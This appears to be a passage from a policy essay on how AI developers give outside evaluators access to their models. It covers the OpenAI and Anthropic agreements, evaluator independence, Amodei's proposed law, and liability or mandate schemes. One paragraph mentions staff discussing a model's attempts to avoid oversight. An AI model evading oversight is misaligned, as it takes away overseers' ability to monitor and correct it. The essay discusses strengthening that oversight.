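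METR has more freedom within a narrower area. It can set its own priorities and design its own experiments, but only for the selected training run. In a footnote highlighted by Mother Jones, OpenAI acknowledged that this would be less extensive than METR's October proposal, in which METR sought access to code and infrastructure comparable to an employee's. The magazine also complains that OpenAI has the final say over much of what the assessors investigate. Its parent organisation, the Center for Investigative Reporting, is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, which OpenAI denies. The lawsuit is a reason to read the magazine's interpretation with some care, though OpenAI wrote the footnote itself.

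OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the assessors get deep access to the tools and models that matter most for the claims they are testing. Tomek Korbak, one of the dismissed safety researchers, replied that the arrangement amounts to hiring evaluators "to do a specific job". He called Altman's promise an overstatement and said OpenAI now wants to drop it quietly.

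OpenAI has a fair point that a first assessment needs limits, since six newcomers couldn't usefully read everything. But the result shouldn't be called employee-like, because employees don't normally need approval to talk to each other. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but thinks they fall short of the pledge, which seems right. He also thinks Goodfire's work, intended mainly for OpenAI's researchers, looks much like ordinary contract work. It may make the models safer, but it shouldn't count as independent oversight.

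### What Anthropic has agreed

Anthropic's first agreement was with Faculty, Accenture's AI business. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Faculty will test models and their safeguards, try to provoke bad behaviour, and assess whether models act as intended. Embedded evaluators would have access comparable to an employee's, so they could observe a model's training, follow decisions about its release and speak directly to staff. But Anthropic said many details were still unsettled and there were no standards for what evaluators should see or how they should report it. The public therefore can't compare this agreement with OpenAI's item by item.

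Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work. The American Conservative describes this as Anthropic paying Accenture $1 billion, which isn't what Anthropic announced. Anthropic does pay for Accenture's work, but AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic wants pooled or government money to replace this arrangement in the long term.

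Accenture also has other business with Anthropic. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that the two have run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. A consulting firm that sells services built on Claude has an interest in Claude's reputation. A critical report from Faculty could cost its parent company money, even if Faculty does excellent work.

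Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR had begun work with employee-like access and that SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, was also an evaluator. METR takes no money from AI companies or their executives, but critics such as David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, question its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Having several evaluators helps because Anthropic would find it harder to dismiss a fault that both METR and Faculty had found.

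### The evaluators' conditions and the White House Accord

On 18 September, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations, many of them evaluators, published an open letter through the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group. In AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), they ask for:

- evaluators that developers don't own or govern, that have no other significant business with them, and whose pay doesn't depend on the findings;
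- several evaluators with different expertise, who are free to explain where they disagree;
- openness about methods, access and findings, and direct communication with the company's board;
- protection from retaliation, including funding that continues after an unflattering report;
- access equivalent to that of highly privileged employees, except to sensitive data about customers and other third parties.

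Anthropic and OpenAI have both met the demand to use several evaluators. Accenture's joint business with Anthropic appears to conflict with the first condition, and OpenAI's November agreements don't meet the last. Protection from retaliation is the hardest condition to provide by contract. A developer can promise not to sue an evaluator or cut off its pay, but that promise gives little protection if the developer never invites the evaluator back.

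The Forum's own standard for independence, AEF-1, has this weakness too. Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that AEF-1 can't stop the hope of future access from influencing an evaluation, and that its employment check misses recent jobs and pending offers. He imagines an evaluator who writes a favourable report for fear that the developer won't otherwise hire him or invite him back. Better disclosure rules could reveal pending job offers, but the hope of future invitations will remain a problem as long as the developer decides who gets them.

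Six large technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement, on 29 September. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), the signatories promise to monitor what their systems can do and whether they follow human intentions, and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reports that nobody had settled how evaluators would be funded, how much access they would get or whom they would report to. OpenAI says its November agreements support its commitments under the Accord. Because the Accord leaves the level of access open, a signatory could make a similar claim after letting one auditor read its safety policies for a week.

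### What Amodei now asks of legislators

Two months after the Accord, the head of one signatory called for a law. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wants legislation built on five principles. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) and Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* give the details:

1. Developers would assess the risks of training and using a model internally, as well as of releasing it.
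2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models, and the government could block unsafe ones.
3. Evaluators with employee-like access would work inside each company.
4. A developer might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable model to help build its successors.
5. A developer whose models passed certain levels of ability could go no further until its safeguards had improved to match.

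Amodei welcomes the Accord but still wants a law, because he argues that a single company abandoning its commitments would be enough to endanger the public. Voluntary commitments are also limited because a company that waits alone loses time to its rivals, whereas a legal wait would delay them all equally. Anthropic plans to try a voluntary wait of 14 days, less than a quarter of the shortest wait Amodei suggests for the law.

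His proposals also suit Anthropic in some respects, since it already works with embedded evaluators and could comply sooner than a newcomer. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a response to the September essay, Karpf (2026) questioned whether the industry should police itself at all, and noted that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public. These are good reasons for legislators to write the terms themselves, but they don't weaken the argument that promises bind only the companies that keep them.

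Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports the principles but doubts that mandatory tests and risk reports would constrain companies much, because a company could satisfy the wording and ignore the purpose. He claims that Anthropic itself wrote one safety framework to comply with California's SB 53 and keeps another that it treats as the real one. An access mandate is somewhat harder to evade this way, because the examiner can look for evidence that the developer left out.

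None of the four federal bills at the centre of this debate in early December was mainly about outside examination. One, from Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders, would permanently ban superintelligent AI. Amodei supports the other three, known as MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security, as part of his case for tighter controls on technology exports to China. The audits under Illinois's SB 315 start only in 2028 and need not involve a raw model. Unless Congress moves unusually fast, American developers will therefore decide for at least another year how much of their models outsiders may see.

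### Access in exchange for liability protection

A law could leave access voluntary but reward it. A developer that gave examiners access on terms set by the regulator would get some protection, such as a limit on damages, if its model later harmed someone. It would lose the protection if it had withheld a version of the model or misled the examiners.

Whether a developer accepts depends on how likely it thinks a lawsuit is. Suppose the developer of Larch puts the yearly chance of a $1 billion claim at 1%, an average cost of $10 million a year. Halving the damages would save it $5 million a year, more than the $2.09 million that an examination without delay cost in the earlier example. If it put the chance at 0.1%, it would expect to save only $500,000 a year and would refuse. Overconfident developers would therefore be the least likely to join, although they may need examining most.

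The reward of halved damages also gives no incentive to companies that couldn't pay even the reduced amount. A start-up with $20 million in assets would go bankrupt whether it owed $1 billion or $500 million.

Amodei opposes this kind of trade. In the passage Mowshowitz quotes, he argues that companies that comply with AI legislation should still be liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. A narrower reward would partly address his objection. Courts could refuse to admit a developer's communications with examiners as evidence against it, but still let victims prove the same facts from other sources. Developers would then have less reason to withhold concerns from examiners, and victims would lose much less than under a limit on damages.

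The voluntary scheme would be working if developers with poor safety records joined it, accepted examiners they hadn't chosen, and fixed the faults those examiners found. Legislators should also check that victims still receive compensation. A lower incident rate among participating developers would be weak evidence that the scheme works, because careful developers are more likely to join.

### A mandate that applies when agreement fails

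The other possibility is to let developers and examiners agree on their own terms, with a regulator that can order access if that fails. The law would have to define failure precisely. For example, it could say that the arrangement has failed if the two sides don't agree within, say, 30 days, if the developer refuses something the examiner needs to answer an agreed question, or if the developer doesn't let the examiner check a repair. The last condition would have covered GPT-5.5's final safeguards.

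In Apollo's case, a refusal to provide internal messages could go to the regulator. The regulator could order OpenAI to hand over only the messages from a three-month period in which staff discussed one model's attempts to avoid oversight, rather than open its whole messaging system. Customers' details and unrelated personal material would be removed first. OpenAI could object to a judge before facing a penalty.

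The order must give the examiner at least as much access as a reasonable agreement would. Otherwise a developer could do better by letting the talks fail. The regulator also has to act quickly, because an order that takes six months comes too late for a four-month assessment. And it should be able to send a different examiner, so that an examiner who complains about a refusal doesn't risk losing their only access to the company.

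This option fits the problems of 2026 better than liability protection does. It would keep the speed of the September agreements and leave willing developers largely alone, while giving examiners recourse when a company narrows the access it promised. But it needs a regulator with enough technical staff to judge whether a refused request was reasonable. The EU has the legal powers for something similar but has yet to show that it can use them.

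Each report should list how many requests the developer granted, narrowed and refused, because the number of orders would be a poor measure of success. If the regulator issued none, developers might be cooperating fully, or examiners might have stopped asking for anything controversial. Suppose examiners make 50 requests a year before the law and developers refuse 10. If refusals then fall to two while requests stay at about 50, the threat of an order is probably working. If requests also fall, to 30, examiners may be avoiding requests they expect developers to refuse.
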